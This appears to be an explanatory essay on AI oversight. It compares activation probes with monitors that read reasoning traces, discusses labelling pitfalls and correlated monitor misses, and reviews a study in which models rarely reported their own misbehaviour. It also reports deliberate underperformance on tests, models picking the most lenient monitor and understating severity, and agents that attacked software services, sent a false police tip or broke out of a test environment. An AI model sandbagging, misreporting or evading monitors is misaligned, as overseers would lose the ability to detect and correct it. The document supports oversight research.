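An activation monitor looks for signs of misbehaviour in the numbers inside a network. The simplest kind is a probe. Researchers collect runs that they have labelled as good or bad and record the internal numbers $h$ at one layer. They then choose weights $w$ and a constant $k$ so that

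$$p(\text{bad}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+k)}}$$

is high for the bad runs and low for the good ones. When the model is in use, the software calculates $p$ for each new token and raises a flag if it passes a cut-off.

A probe like this takes little computation. If a layer produces 8,192 numbers per token, the probe needs about 8,192 multiplications, on numbers that the network has already computed. A large language model used as a monitor needs billions to read the same token. A probe could also, in principle, detect a decision that the model never writes down, such as Astra's decision to do badly on a test.

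The evidence so far is limited. Probes found answers early in *Reasoning Theater*, but interpretability tools added nothing beyond what the transcript showed in *Would this change your answer?*. Neither study involved an agent trying to hide sabotage.

Understanding a network in full is much further off than detecting one property with a probe. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to practical problems on which it could measure progress. Probes fit that more modest programme. OpenAI is investigating them as an alternative to reading reasoning traces, but says it is unsure whether this and its other efforts will preserve confidence in monitoring as models improve.

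A probe also depends on its labels, and some of the best labels come from readable traces. A program can detect that an agent has edited a test, but not whether a wrong answer was deliberate. Suppose a model fails deliberately in 100 runs and the traces reveal this in 60 of them. If researchers label the runs by reading the traces, they will label the other 40 as unintentional mistakes. Training on those labels then teaches the probe to overlook deliberate failures that the traces don't reveal, even though researchers need it to catch them.

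Researchers can avoid this by telling the model to fail, so that they know the right label without reading anything. The probe may then learn to detect the instruction instead of the intention, and miss a model that fails on purpose without being told to. Further training could also change what a model's internal numbers represent, so researchers might need new labels for each new version.

Shared labels can also give two monitors the same blind spots. If a trace monitor and a probe each miss 40% of bad runs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

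$$0.4^2+0.4(1-0.4)\rho=0.16+0.24\rho.$$

If the monitor and the probe miss bad runs independently, only 16% of bad runs get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 28% do, and if they miss exactly the same runs, the probe adds nothing. Drawing on 25 expert interviews, UK AISI examined which properties of current AI systems each oversight method relies on. Developers need that information to judge whether their safeguards would fail together.

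### Asking models to report themselves

A developer could also train a model to admit what it has done. Pachocki mentions such "confessions" as one way to combine ideas from trace and activation monitoring. Golchin and Wetter (2026) report in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* that Lee and colleagues trained agents to use a tool for reporting their own scheming, and that this reduced undetected scheming more than comparable external monitors did.

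Golchin and Wetter tested whether models would report themselves without such training. They gave four open-weight models 150 prompts designed to elicit misbehavior, such as a hard math problem with a leaked answer, or a request for financial advice that included the user's age. The models had tools to alert an AI or human monitor. GPT-5 then judged whether the model had misbehaved in each session, and how seriously.

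When reporting was optional, self-reports averaged about 16% of the number of cases that warranted one. This rose to about 87% when the instructions required at least one use of the tools, and to about 147% when the instructions tied the model's evaluation to using them. The excess is not surprising, because the reward was for using a tool rather than for reporting accurately.

Golchin and Wetter's most striking finding is that the models never reported high-severity misbehaviour under any of these conditions. But this seems to depend on the models' own severity ratings, because they also describe a high-severity case that DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported as low-severity. A reviewer who relied on those ratings would still have given the case the wrong priority.

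When the models could choose between an AI monitor and a junior, senior or lead human monitor, they mostly chose the AI or the junior human and almost never the lead. Golchin and Wetter conclude that models seek out the most lenient monitor. That may be right, but a model that rates its offence as minor could also choose a junior monitor because senior ones normally handle serious cases.

They interpret low reporting as unwillingness because these models are good at using tools. But the hint experiments suggest that a model can be able to use a reporting tool without having noticed anything to report. The study is good evidence that developers can't rely on self-reports from models that haven't been trained to report, but it doesn't show that self-reports would fail after such training.

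### Accountability and its price

In the Lawfare essay *Suspicious Minds*, the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argued that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that gains in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, they cited OpenAI agents that attacked the software service RubyGems, an Anthropic agent that sent a false tip to a real police department, and a Google model that broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

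Readable reasoning mattered in the Hugging Face investigation because it suggested that the agents were targeting the grader more than answer keys. The distinction matters for deciding who was at fault, because a poorly secured answer key and a badly designed grading scheme are different mistakes, possibly made by different people. A probe that reported a 97% chance of misbehaviour would help stop an attack but explain much less about it afterwards.

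Keeping and reading traces has drawbacks too. TNW reported that OpenAI has put the extra compute for monitoring its own systems at 20%. Traces can also contain whatever users have told the model. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run doesn't, and that the law on this is less developed than the technology. A probe could reduce the intrusion by flagging a few sessions, but people would still have to read those.

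### Where the two programmes meet and part

Much of the work serves both programmes. Both need complete records of agents' actions, test cases in which researchers know what the model did, and outsiders with enough access to check the results. Both also need developers to keep monitors out of the training reward, since an agent that can learn to fool a monitor that reads its trace might learn to fool a probe in the same way.

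The programmes conflict when a company finds a design that makes its models more capable but lets them write less. Under the Frontier Model Forum's recommendation, the company should prefer the older design until interpretability gives similar insight. The company could test this by planting the same misbehaviour in models of both designs. If a monitor reading the trace caught 90% of bad runs in the old model, and a probe caught 60% in the new one at the same false-positive rate, the probe would not yet be a replacement. OpenAI's promise also allows for a replacement but doesn't specify how good it would have to be.

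Regulators could either limit how much a network may compute between readable tokens, or require a minimum detection rate and let companies decide how to reach it. Evaluators can check a compute limit before training begins, but it might block a safe design that people could monitor in some other way. A required detection rate would give companies a reason to invest in better probes, but it would depend on tests that a model like Astra may be able to fail or pass on purpose.

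Developers also have to choose how to spend their research budgets, because staff who build probes aren't studying why traces are becoming less informative. If developers keep reasoning readable while they build probes, they can use the traces to label data for the probes and check their results, which they couldn't do if they gave up readable reasoning first.
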